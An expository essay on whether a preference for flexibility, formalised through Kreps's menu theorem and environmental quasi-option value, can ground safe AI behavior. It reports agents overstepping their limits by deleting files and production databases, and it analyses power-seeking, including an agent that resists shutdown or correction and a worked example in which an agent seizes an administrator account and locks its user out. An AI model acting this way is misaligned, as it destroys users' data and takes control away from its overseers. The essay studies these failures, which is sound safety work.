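# Can a preference for flexibility ground safe behavior in AI agents?

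## The question and a worked example

A preference for flexibility ranks every set of options at least as high as any smaller set it contains. A traveller who doesn't yet know which day she will want to fly shows this preference when she pays extra for an open ticket, which covers every day that a dated one would. Economists have had formal models of this preference since 1979, when David Kreps gave axioms for ranking menus of options. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, reached similar ideas while trying to stop artificial agents from wrecking things that nobody had thought to mention to them. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model that runs commands on someone's computer.

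In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. The reward depends only on the box, so if a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over if that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no weight, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a great deal of damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) compares this problem to incomplete contracts in economics, which leave cases out because drafters make mistakes and because thinking through every case would take too much effort.

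The vase problem also arises with files. In one task from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a script that appends one text file to another and does not append the same lines again on a second run. An agent met that requirement by emptying the second file. Across 150 such tasks, frontier coding agents completed 95%, but only 37% without the harm that the test looked for. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues searched for wordings that led weaker models into harm and kept the ones that succeeded. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower rates of harm for 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, though these also contain traps. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included a change the user had not authorised, and the figure was 4.1% on tasks with an unambiguous request. Outside the benchmarks, an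 agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a more damaging case.

A designer who cannot list everything that matters might ask the agent to keep options open. Breaking the vase and emptying the file both take away something that people could have done next. An agent that valued open options might avoid both without specific instructions about vases or files. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes this approach as an attempt to express "do no harm" through the options available in the environment. *Optionality Preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the much stronger claim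 that any sufficiently advanced intelligence acting under uncertainty has strategic reasons to preserve the space of possible futures, so people might not need to specify human values for it.

An agent that values keeping options open has a reason to stay switched on, keep its passwords and avoid correction, because doing so preserves its own options. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available, which they count as seeking power. Reversing the preference does not obviously help, since Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for having influence may destroy the vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

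### Basic concepts

Most of the AI work on this subject models decision-making as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, a complete description of whatever matters to the problem, such as which files are on the disk and who holds which password. The agent picks an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action, so earlier history matters only through what the state records. Doing nothing is also an action. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state.

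A reward function represents a goal by giving a number to each state, or to each action in each state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* times its size, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 now. The attainable value of a state *s* for a goal *R* is the most discounted reward an agent could expect to collect from *s* if it pursued *R* as well as possible:

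$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right], \qquad s_0 = s,$$

where the maximum runs over all policies π. The goal *R* need not be the agent's own. One can ask how much a cleaning robot could collect from a room if its reward were for watering the plants. The answer drops when the robot breaks the watering can, although its actual reward, for clean floors, may not change at all. Several of the proposals for limiting damage rest on this difference.

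A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. An action is irreversible if the agent can no longer return to some earlier state afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to separate these easily confused ideas. An agent that breaks a vase by walking through it on its way across a room does something irreversible that the task did not require, since it could have taken slightly longer and gone around. An agent that makes an omelette also does something irreversible, but the task requires breaking eggs. A rule that the agent must always be able to return to the starting state would forbid the omelette, however much the user wanted it. They therefore prefer an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward when it disturbs what it could otherwise reach or achieve. The penalty can be large enough to outweigh the time saved by walking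 through the vase but still small compared with the reward for making the omelette.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on who is trying to undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a computer's earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever is restoring it must have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the change in the meantime. If an agent changes the only password to a machine, the machine's owner no longer meets the second condition, so only the agent can reverse the change.

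A menu is the set of outcomes, or of probability distributions over outcomes, that a chooser can still bring about. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assigns a menu to every point in a decision tree. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the branch whose menu contains the best item for its goal, so if it already knows its goal, the other items have no value to it. A longer menu has value of its own only to a chooser who does not yet know which item will be wanted, and anyone who has given an agent incomplete instructions is in that position.

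### The full disk

Suppose a disk is nearly full and the user tells an agent to free some space. Requests like this have caused trouble. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) sorted 437 harmless-looking wording changes that had led Claude 4.5 Haiku to behave unsafely. In 100 of them, the request stressed a clean or tidy result, sometimes when space was short, and the agent treated source files and backups as clutter.

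The agent in the example chooses once among four actions. It can delete an old archive, which frees all the space the user asked for and earns a task reward of 1. It can compress the archive, which frees most of the space and earns 0.8. It can take over the administrator account, free the space from the system's reserve, and lock the user out, which also earns 1. Doing nothing earns 0.

Three outcomes may matter later. A is a report that needs the archive, B is a report that doesn't, and C is the agent running its own jobs on the machine, which requires the administrator account. No other copy of the archive exists, so deleting it leaves both the agent and the user with only B. Compressing it loses no data and leaves both A and B. Taking over the account keeps the archive intact and adds C to the agent's options, but it shuts the user out of the machine. The user can then write only B, which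 needs nothing from the machine. The agent has only one chance to take the account, so if it declines, it never gets C.

| Action | Task reward | Agent's menu | User's menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the archive | 1 | {B} | {B} |
| Compress the archive | 0.8 | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| Take over the account | 1 | {A, B, C} | {B} |
| Do nothing | 0 | {A, B} | {A, B} |

Each outcome corresponds to one possible later goal. The three goals are equally likely, and each is worth 1 if met and 0 if not. Without discounting, the average attainable value is 1/3 for the menu {B}, 2/3 for {A, B} and 1 for {A, B, C}. A user estimating the probabilities would be unlikely to give C as much as 1/3. But several measures in this field draw goals at random, so they give C the same weight as A and B.

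An agent that maximises task reward alone never chooses compressing. Deleting and taking over each earn 1, compressing earns 0.8, and doing nothing earns the least. Discounting doesn't change this order, because all the task rewards arrive at the same step and shrink by the same factor. Randomising doesn't help either, because an agent that compresses with probability *p* has an expected reward of at most 1 − 0.2*p*, which is highest at *p* = 0. Even if better software raised the reward for compressing to 0.99, the agent would still not choose it. The tie between deleting and taking over is arguably worse than the loss of the archive, since it makes the agent indifferent between deleting an old file and locking its user out.

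The assessment changes once later goals count. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study nearly this situation, in which an assistant has to act now and learns the true goal only later. They prove that the best policy trades off the reward the assistant can expect before the goal arrives against the average value it could then attain from its current state, across all the goals it thinks possible. Deleting the archive does well on the first and badly on the second. They also warn that an agent sharing an environment with people perhaps should not maximise its own ability to meet goals, because it could then prevent them from correcting it. Their theorem cannot account for that danger, because the human in their model only announces the goal and has no other effect on the world, so the model includes no human correction for the agent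 to prevent.

The table has a column for that person. The takeover ranks first on the agent's menu, compressing and doing nothing tie for second, and deleting is last. On the user's menu, compressing and doing nothing tie for first, and deleting and the takeover tie for last. The choice of menu therefore determines whether the takeover is the best action or one of the two worst. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that some of the work on side effects has counted only the agent's own future abilities. Compressing ties with doing nothing on both menus, so a preference for keeping options open gives the agent no reason to free any space, and the task reward has to supply one.

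### Three separate claims

The view that agents should value flexibility contains at least three claims, and someone could accept any one of them without the others.

One claim is that valuing flexibility deters irreversible side effects. In the example, the agent gives up 0.2 of task reward to keep outcome A reachable. This claim could be true and still not cover many unwanted side effects, because many of them close off few options. One of the unauthorised actions in *Task Success Is Not Enough* is an extra comment on an internal support ticket. The user may well object to the comment, but it makes hardly any future outcomes unreachable.

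Another is that a preference for flexibility explains why agents would seek power. Tarsney shows that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose a menu than a strictly smaller one contained in it. Survival offers the larger menu, since a destroyed agent has only one outcome distribution left, which a surviving agent could roughly reproduce by doing nothing. But each agent in this argument knows its own goal, and only the person predicting its behaviour does not. A tendency to pick larger menus can therefore appear across many agents even if none of them values flexibility as such. The fact that power helps with most goals also does not yet show that agents will pursue it, let alone that they will do so however much it harms others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob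 a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

The definition of a preference for flexibility does not by itself support the last claim, that a designer who accepts the axioms can derive from them how heavily the agent should penalize closing an option. The definition requires {A, B} to rank at least as high as {B}, but it does not set the size of the difference. If one agent values the addition of A at 0.1 and another values it at 0.5, both satisfy the definition, yet the first deletes the archive and the second compresses it.

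## Kreps's theorem on preferring larger menus

Someone could rank {A, B} at least as high as {B} for many reasons, and one comparison doesn't show which. A ranking of every possible menu reveals more. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, proved that if a person's ranking meets two conditions, she chooses as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes, and a simple formula reproduces the whole ranking. Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, had already treated a present decision as fixing what a person can choose from later, when her tastes may be different.

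### Choosing the restaurant before the meal

Kreps starts with a finite set of outcomes, such as meals. A person first picks a menu, which can be any non-empty set of meals, and later picks one meal from it. The theorem is only about her ranking of the menus. The later choice is part of the interpretation.

Suppose she knows that she will want steak more than chicken. Then, as with an agent that knows its goal, a menu is only as good as its best item, so {steak, chicken} is exactly as good as {steak}, and both are better than {chicken}. Combining two menus never produces a menu better than the better of the two.

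Now suppose a diner strictly prefers {steak, chicken} to {steak} and also to {chicken}. A fixed ranking of the two meals can't explain this, because the menu with both would be only as good as the better meal alone. Her preference makes sense if she is uncertain what she will want. Say that with probability 0.9 she will be in the mood for steak, in which case steak is worth 1 to her and chicken 0, and that with probability 0.1 the values will be reversed. Then {steak} is worth 0.9 and {chicken} is worth 0.1. The menu with both is worth 1, because she can wait to find out what she feels like and order that. Adding chicken to {steak} therefore raises the menu's value by 0.1.

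The two moods are taste states, which are possible future rankings of outcomes that a chooser acts as if she were uncertain between. The diner need not think about moods or probabilities. Kreps asked which rankings of menus one could explain this way.

### The axioms and the formula

Kreps assumes that the chooser can compare any two menus and that her comparisons are transitive. He then adds two axioms. Monotonicity is the preference for flexibility itself: a menu is at least as good as any menu it contains. Ordinal submodularity concerns additions that are worth nothing. If adding the options *x*′ to a menu *x* makes it no better, then adding them to a larger menu makes that no better either. With ∼ for indifference, this is

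$$x \sim x \cup x' \;\Longrightarrow\; x \cup x'' \sim x \cup x'' \cup x' \quad \text{for every } x''.$$

An uncertain diner would satisfy this condition. If adding fish to {steak} is worth nothing to her, then she would not prefer fish to steak in any taste state. The menu {steak, chicken} also includes steak, so adding fish to it is worth nothing to her either.

Kreps's Theorem 1 shows that the converse also holds. A complete and transitive ranking of menus satisfies monotonicity and ordinal submodularity if and only if there is a finite set *S* of taste states and a number *U*(*z*, *s*) for each outcome *z* in each state *s*, such that the ranking orders menus by

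$$V(x) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{z \in x} U(z, s).$$

This is an additive representation, which sums the value of the best available option in each taste state. The formula has no separate term for probabilities because *U* already includes them. For the diner, *U* is 0.9 for steak in the steak mood, 0.1 for chicken in the chicken mood, and 0 otherwise.

Using a sum adds no assumption beyond the axioms. Kreps considered rankings produced by any strictly increasing function of the best values in each state, and every such ranking can also be produced by a sum. Anyone who satisfies the axioms can therefore be treated as adding, even if she combines the taste states in some other way.

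### How the proof finds the taste states

Surprisingly, Kreps derives the taste states from the ranking of menus rather than assuming them. His construction begins with a relation of domination, in which a menu *x* dominates a menu *x*′ if adding *x*′ to *x* makes *x* no better.

If *x* dominates both *x*′ and *x*″, it also dominates their union. Adding *x*″ to *x* does not improve it, and by ordinal submodularity, neither does then adding *x*′. Because there are finitely many outcomes, repeating this step combines everything *x* dominates into one largest set, *f*(*x*), and *x* is exactly as good as *f*(*x*).

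Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, illustrate these sets with two choosers, Alice and Bob, whose options are letters in the paper and meals here. Alice is sure that she prefers steak to chicken and chicken to fish. For her, the menu {steak} dominates everything, so *f*({steak}) contains all three meals. Bob may turn out to have Alice's ranking, or he may prefer chicken to steak and steak to fish. For him, {steak} dominates fish but not chicken, so *f*({steak}) is {steak, fish}.

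Each of these largest sets defines one taste state. In the state for a set *s*, all outcomes in *s* are equally bad and all others are equally good, so a menu does badly there only if all its items are in *s*. In the state for {steak, fish}, for example, Bob is satisfied only if he can get chicken.

A menu *x* always does badly in the state that belongs to *f*(*x*). Suppose *x* does well in every state where *x*′ does, and in at least one more. Then *x*′ must also do badly in the state of *f*(*x*), so *x*′ lies inside *f*(*x*) and *x* dominates it. This means that *x* is as good as the two menus combined, and by monotonicity it is at least as good as *x*′. If the two were equally good, *x*′ would also dominate *x*, and they would do badly in exactly the same states, which contradicts our assumption. So *x* is strictly better than *x*′.

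The last step is to turn this pattern into a sum. We attach a penalty to each state, which a menu incurs whenever it does badly in that state. We choose the penalties one by one, starting with the sets that rank highest. Any larger set in the collection that contains *s* ranks strictly above *s*, so its penalty is already fixed when we reach *s*. We can then choose the penalty for *s* that puts *s* at the right level.

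For the steak and chicken diner, the collection is {steak}, {chicken} and {steak, chicken}. Every menu incurs the penalty for {steak, chicken}, so we can ignore it when comparing menus. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for having only steak and 0.9 for having only chicken. Then the menu with both scores 0, {steak} scores −0.1 and {chicken} scores −0.9. Adding 1 to each score gives the original values of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. But penalties of 0.4 and 0.6 would produce the same ranking, as would any other pair in which having only chicken carries the larger penalty. So the axioms don't determine how much the diner should give up to keep chicken available.

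### Options that only work together

Monotonicity doesn't imply ordinal submodularity. A coin, a key and a lock provide a counterexample. The key and the lock are each worthless without the other. Someone might rank every collection that contains both above every collection that doesn't, and otherwise be indifferent. She never ranks a collection below a part of it, so she satisfies monotonicity. But adding the key to {coin} is worth nothing to her, while adding it to {coin, lock} is worth a good deal. This violates ordinal submodularity, so by Kreps's theorem no set of taste states can produce her ranking.

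Her preferences are reasonable, but her collections of objects aren't menus in Kreps's sense. A diner gets only one item from a menu, whereas she can use a key and a lock together. Her menus should instead list the final outcomes she can bring about. With a coin and a key, she can spend the coin. If she also has the lock, she can spend the coin or secure her bicycle. A ranking of these sets of outcomes can satisfy both axioms even though her ranking of the objects does not.

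This matters when applying the theorem to a computer. An encrypted backup and the password that decrypts it are complements, like the key and the lock, so a count of the files and passwords an agent has left intact would not measure a menu. The disk-space example avoids the problem because A is a report that someone can write, not the archive needed to write it.

### What a ranking of menus does not reveal

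Even when the axioms hold, the taste states are far from unique. In Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, the standard example is a chooser with three options who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Call the options steak, chicken and fish. Here are two sets of taste states, P and Q, that both fit:

| Meal | P1 | P2 | P3 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
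| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With P, any single meal scores 4, any pair scores 5 and all three score 6. With Q, the scores are 3, 5 and 6. Both rank larger menus higher, but they describe different diners. In every P state the diner has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two meals, while in the Q states she is never indifferent between any two. Combining all six states gives a third representation of the same ranking, so counting her taste states can't show how uncertain she is.

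Probabilities are no easier to recover from choices among menus. The diner in the first example wanted steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1, and a meal she wanted was worth 1. Suppose instead that the two moods are equally likely, that steak is worth 1.8 in the steak mood, and that chicken is worth 0.2 in the chicken mood. The steak menu is still worth 0.9, the chicken menu 0.1, and the menu with both 1. In general, raising a state's probability and shrinking its utilities by the same factor leaves every choice among menus unchanged. A user who would rarely need an old archive, but would then need it desperately, could rank menus exactly like one who would often find it slightly useful.

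Kreps calls the approach descriptive. It uses uncertainty about tastes to make sense of choices people already make, and the theorem includes no argument that people ought to make them. The theorem also doesn't specify what evidence might arrive between choosing a menu and choosing from it. A designer who builds monotonicity into an agent has to justify it on other grounds.

### Menus of lotteries

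In 2001 Dekel and colleagues removed much of the ambiguity by making the menu items lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. A menu might offer a choice between steak for certain and an even chance of chicken or fish.

They require a complete and transitive ranking of these menus that doesn't rank them all equally. The ranking must also be continuous, so that a strict preference between two menus remains after a small enough change to either. The substantial addition is independence, which concerns mixtures of menus. Mixing *x* with *y* in proportion λ gives the menu of all lotteries that yield some item of *x* with probability λ and some item of *y* otherwise. Under independence, if *x* is strictly better than *x*′, then mixing each with the same *y* in the same proportion λ > 0 leaves the mixture with *x* strictly better.

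The argument for independence goes roughly like this. One restaurant flips a coin and offers the diner {steak, chicken} on heads and soup on tails. Another makes her commit before the flip, either to "steak if heads, soup if tails" or to "chicken if heads, soup if tails". If she doesn't care when she learns how the coin fell, and she is confident that her later tastes will obey expected utility theory, the two restaurants should be equally good to her, because she would order steak in the same moods at both. So the coin flip should not change how she ranks the menus she might get on heads.

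Add monotonicity and the ranking has the form

$$V(x) = \int_S \sup_{\beta \in x} U(\beta, s)\, \mu(ds),$$

where β is a lottery, *U*(·, *s*) is an expected-utility function for each taste state *s*, and μ gives each state or group of states a weight that is never negative. The integral replaces Kreps's sum because there may be infinitely many states. The supremum is the best value on the menu, or the level that the items approach if no item quite reaches it.

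Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) corrected two errors in the original paper in a corrigendum under the same title. The additive formula needs a stronger form of continuity if the ranking may violate monotonicity. This condition limits how fast a menu's value can change as the menu changes. Monotonic rankings don't need it, so the axioms above are both necessary and sufficient for the formula when the ranking shows a preference for flexibility.

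The other correction concerned a weaker version of independence. The counterexample, which came from Jacob Sagi, values a menu by multiplying its best values in two taste states. Suppose option *a* is worth 0 in both states, and option *b* is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Adding *b* to {*a*} leaves the product at 0. But if the menu also includes a third item worth 0.5 in both states, adding *b* raises the product from 0.25 to 0.5. This breaks ordinal submodularity even though every item is a final outcome. A designer who multiplied an agent's scores on different goals could run into the same problem.

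With full independence it can't arise, because ordinal submodularity then follows from the other axioms. Suppose adding *x*′ to *x* is worth nothing. If adding *x*′ to *x* ∪ *x*″ were worth something, then by independence, adding it to the second menu in an even mixture of *x* with *x* ∪ *x*″ would make the mixture strictly better. But every lottery in this improved mixture also belongs to the even mixture of *x* ∪ *x*′ with *x* ∪ *x*″, so by monotonicity that third mixture is at least as good as the improved one. Since *x* and *x* ∪ *x*′ are equally good, independence also implies that the third mixture is only as good as the original. This is a contradiction, so adding *x*′ must be worth nothing on the larger menu too.

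Lotteries also distinguish P from Q. Suppose a menu offers steak or a lottery with even chances of chicken and fish, and we add a lottery with even chances of steak and chicken. Under P the menu's value stays at 5, because the new lottery is never strictly the best choice. Under Q it rises from 4.5 to 5, because the new lottery is the best choice in state Q2, where chicken is worth 2, steak 1 and fish 0. A diner who values the addition can't have the P states. Dekel and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many taste states and each is an expected-utility ranking, every such representation of the same preference has the same states. When there are infinitely many, the sets of states are the same once we include their limits. We can then compare how uncertain two people are. If one cares about an addition to a menu whenever the other does, her taste states include all of the other's,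 and she is the more uncertain of the two.

The probabilities still can't be recovered from choices, because raising a state's weight and shrinking its utilities in proportion leaves the choices unchanged. Theories that do recover probabilities usually assume that a prize is worth the same in every state, but a preference for flexibility arises precisely because a prize's value varies between states. Dekel and colleagues suggest assuming that some good, such as money, has the same value whatever the diner feels like eating, so that it can serve as a common measure.

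### Recovering the probabilities

Two later papers get the probabilities from additional data. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses events that everyone can observe. A retailer signs a contract with a supplier today and will learn tomorrow whether demand is high or low. Demand is private, but consumer confidence is public, so the contract can offer a different menu of quantities at each level of confidence. Suppose the two levels of confidence are equally likely, and the retailer is indifferent between a small improvement in the high-demand option under high confidence and one three times as large under low confidence. Then she must think high demand is three times as likely when confidence is high. If a similar comparison shows that she thinks low demand is half as likely when confidence is high, the probability of high demand is 0.6 under high confidence and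 0.2 under low. The method requires that her tastes for quantities at a given level of demand not depend on consumer confidence, and that confidence shift her beliefs enough to tell the tastes apart.

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, look at what people later choose from the menu. If the diner orders chicken from {steak, chicken} on one visit in ten, the chicken mood has probability 0.1. Adding chicken was worth 0.1 to her in advance, so having it when she wants it must be worth 1 more than having steak. This calculation assumes that her expectations match her later behaviour, and the paper gives two conditions for that. Any option that makes a menu strictly better must sometimes be chosen from it, and any option that is sometimes chosen, other than to break a tie, must make the menu strictly better.

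We also learn something when these conditions fail. If she was never willing to pay to have fish on the menu but sometimes orders it, she overlooked one of her future tastes. If she pays for options she never uses, she may value freedom of choice for its own sake, as Ahn and Sarver suggest. Kreps's formula fits her ranking of menus equally well in both cases.

### When the smaller menu is better

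Some people pay to have fewer options. Economists call this a preference for commitment, and work on it goes back to Strotz in 1955. In Strotz's account, a person's preferences change between planning and acting, so she limits her later choices to keep her future self from abandoning the plan.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain the same behaviour without any change of preferences. Someone decides in the morning where to have lunch. She would rather eat a vegetarian dish than a hamburger, but she knows that if hamburgers are on the menu at lunchtime she will crave one. She may therefore rank {vegetarian} above {vegetarian, hamburger}, which violates monotonicity. She may also rank {vegetarian, hamburger} above {hamburger}, because she expects to resist. They value a menu by

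$$W(x) = \max_{z \in x}\,[u(z) + v(z)] - \max_{y \in x} v(y),$$

where *u* is how good an option is when there is no alternative and *v* is how tempting it is.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and the hamburger has *u* = 4 and *v* = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth 4. A menu with both is worth 10 − 3 = 7, because she orders the vegetarian dish but loses 3 by resisting the hamburger. If the hamburger's temptation *v* rises to 8, she gives in and orders it. The menu with both is then worth (4 + 8) − 8 = 4, the same as the hamburger alone.

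Gul and Pesendorfer replace monotonicity with the assumption that the union of two menus ranks between them or level with one of them. They acknowledge that this excludes some plausible kinds of temptation. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, one menu has a healthy snack and a sweet one, and the other has the same healthy snack and a salty one. A person who might crave either sweet or salty food could find the combined menu worse than both. Dropping monotonicity lets the lottery model represent her preference by giving some taste states negative weight, so that a menu loses value if it would satisfy her tastes in those states. People may also prefer a smaller menu because it gives them a strategic advantage or because a long list is hard to think through.

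Monotonicity is therefore a substantive assumption that a sensible person may reject. A user who refuses to give an agent the administrator password rejects it for the agent's menu. She prefers the agent to have {A, B} rather than {A, B, C} because she worries about how it would use C, a worry that has little to do with temptation.

### Scoring the full disk

Suppose the agent in the disk-space example has three equally likely taste states, each favouring a different outcome and giving it a value of 1. Kreps's formula then gives the agent's menus the same scores as the average attainable value did: 1/3 for {B} after deleting the archive, 2/3 for {A, B} after compressing it, and 1 for {A, B, C} after the takeover. Work on power-seeking uses the same arithmetic.

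Different probabilities produce different scores, and the axioms allow all of them:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Delete | Compress | Take over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.30, 0.69, 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row shows that the agent may gain nothing from C. If no taste state makes it prefer C to both reports, then {A, B, C} is only as good as {A, B}. But no choice of taste states can make the takeover rank *below* compressing, since that would violate monotonicity.

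The task rewards make this worse. Suppose the agent maximises its task reward plus κ times the score of its own menu, where κ is a positive number that the designer picks. The takeover earns 0.2 more task reward than compressing, so its total is at least 0.2 higher for every κ and every set of taste states. Without the preference for flexibility, the agent is indifferent between deleting the archive and locking the user out, but adding that preference makes it strictly prefer locking the user out, as long as A has any value to the agent.

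Scoring the user's menu instead changes the answer. With equal probabilities, compressing scores 0.8 + 2κ/3, while deleting and taking over each score 1 + κ/3, so the agent compresses the archive whenever κ is above 0.6. Monotonicity and ordinal submodularity also hold at κ = 0.5, where the agent doesn't compress the archive.

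## Irreversible choices when information is still to come

Kreps's axioms leave the designer to choose κ, the weight on a menu's score. Five years before his theorem, environmental economists had studied a problem where the chooser starts with explicit beliefs about what she may learn, so the premium for keeping an option can be calculated. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, took up Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a probabilistic phenomenon as certain. They asked whether to develop a natural area when the development is irreversible and people will later know more about what the area is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests.

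### The forest

Suppose a planner has two periods in which she can develop a forest, but she can never restore it once developed. Developed land yields 1 per period. Undeveloped forest yields 0.5 in the first period. In the second period, it yields 3 with probability 0.3, for example if one of its plants turns out to have a medical use, and 0 otherwise.

| Now | Before the second choice | Later | Total expected value |
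| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Develop | Makes no difference | Stays developed | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Preserve | She learns nothing | Develop | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Preserve | She learns what the forest is worth | Preserve if 3, develop if 0 | 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.1 |

In the middle row, she develops later because the forest's expected yield, 0.9, is below 1. She should develop now if she expects to learn nothing, but wait if she expects to learn the forest's value in time.

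Quasi-option value is what learning adds to the worth of preserving, here 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6. If *P* and *D* are the later yields from preserving and developing, then

$$\text{quasi-option value} = \mathbb{E}[\max(P, D)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[P], \mathbb{E}[D]) = 1.6 - 1.$$

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this difference is never negative, because choosing after the information arrives can't do worse on average than choosing before. This result doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk, since the planner only adds up expected yields.

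The premium corrects the error of replacing each uncertain yield with its average before choosing. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this error. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) describes the premium as a shadow tax on development. An analyst who uses averages values developing at 2 and preserving at 1.5, but a tax of 0.6 reduces the value of developing to 1.4, so she correctly chooses to preserve.

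The tax doesn't always stop the development. If the probability of the high yield were 0.2, the premium would be 0.4 and preserving would be worth 1.9, so the planner should develop at once, even though she can't undo it and would learn more by waiting. Preserving is the better choice when the probability is above 0.25 with learning, or above 0.5 without it.

Some economists get a different number for the same example. OECD's *Quasi-option value* compares waiting with the better of two permanent commitments, developing now (2) and preserving for good (1.4), which gives 0.1. The option value that Dixit and Pindyck use for business investments is also 0.1 here. Fisher argued that their measure equals quasi-option value, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the two can differ. Fisher subtracts the value of the best plan without learning from the value of the best plan with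 it and cancels the terms they share, which works only if both plans start with the same action. Here the planner would develop now if she were not going to learn anything, and preserve if she were. Learning raises the value of preserving by 0.6, but it raises the value of her best plan by only 0.1, because she could get 2 without it by developing now.

### From an axiom to an amount

If the planner develops, her later menu is {develop}, and if she preserves, it is {develop, preserve}. Monotonicity requires only that the second menu be at least as good as the first. Given her beliefs, the second is worth 1.6 and the first is worth 1. The sum that gives these values has the form of Kreps's formula, with one state for each thing she may discover, but Kreps infers the uncertainty from choices among menus, whereas the planner states her probabilities and yields. The premium is in the same units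 as the yields, so there is no κ to choose. Anyone who thinks a premium of 0.6 is too high has to dispute one of her probabilities or yields.

A planner who already takes future learning into account doesn't need to add the premium separately. The OECD chapter quotes Freeman and colleagues, who call the calculation redundant for anyone who knows how to plan this way. At a probability of 0.2, preserving the forest is worth 1.9 with learning already included. Adding a premium of 0.4 would raise that to 2.3, and the planner would wrongly keep the forest. An agent that planned correctly over both periods and also received a reward for keeping options open would make the same mistake.

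Estimates of the premium's size are rare. The OECD chapter reports one for forests in Costa Rica, where the premium justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, 158 people needed compensation to commit now instead of learning for another year, and it came to more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement.

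### When waiting teaches nothing

Fisher and Hanemann (1986) state in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* that later observations have no economic value if they don't change the decision-maker's beliefs or if the decision-maker can't act on them. In either case, preserving the forest is worth at most 1.5, and the planner should develop it.

The premium is smaller when the information is imperfect. Suppose the planner will get a survey that identifies the forest's value correctly with probability *a*, whatever that value is. If she follows the survey, her expected later yield is 0.3 + 1.3*a*. If the survey is right 80% of the time, the premium falls from 0.6 to 0.34, and developing now is again the better choice. She should wait only if the survey is right more than about 92% of the time.

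An agent also learns nothing by waiting if the information comes only from acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) give the example of oil off the California coast, where only exploratory wells can show whether the rock holds oil in commercial quantities. If developing a tenth of the forest were the only way to learn the value of the rest, a pilot development would be worth 2.09, compared with 2 for developing everything and 1.5 for leaving everything alone. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, makes a similar point about releasing genetically modified organisms. Fisher and Hanemann doubt that such cases are typical of conservation, because the main uncertainty there is usually about what nature is worth, and biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing any of it.

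### When better information favours the irreversible choice

In the forest example, better information can only raise the value of preserving relative to developing, since developing is worth 2 whatever the planner would have found out. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves this for all-or-nothing choices in general. Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the tendency to choose more flexibly when more information is coming. When the choice is a matter of degree, the effect holds in some problems but not in others.

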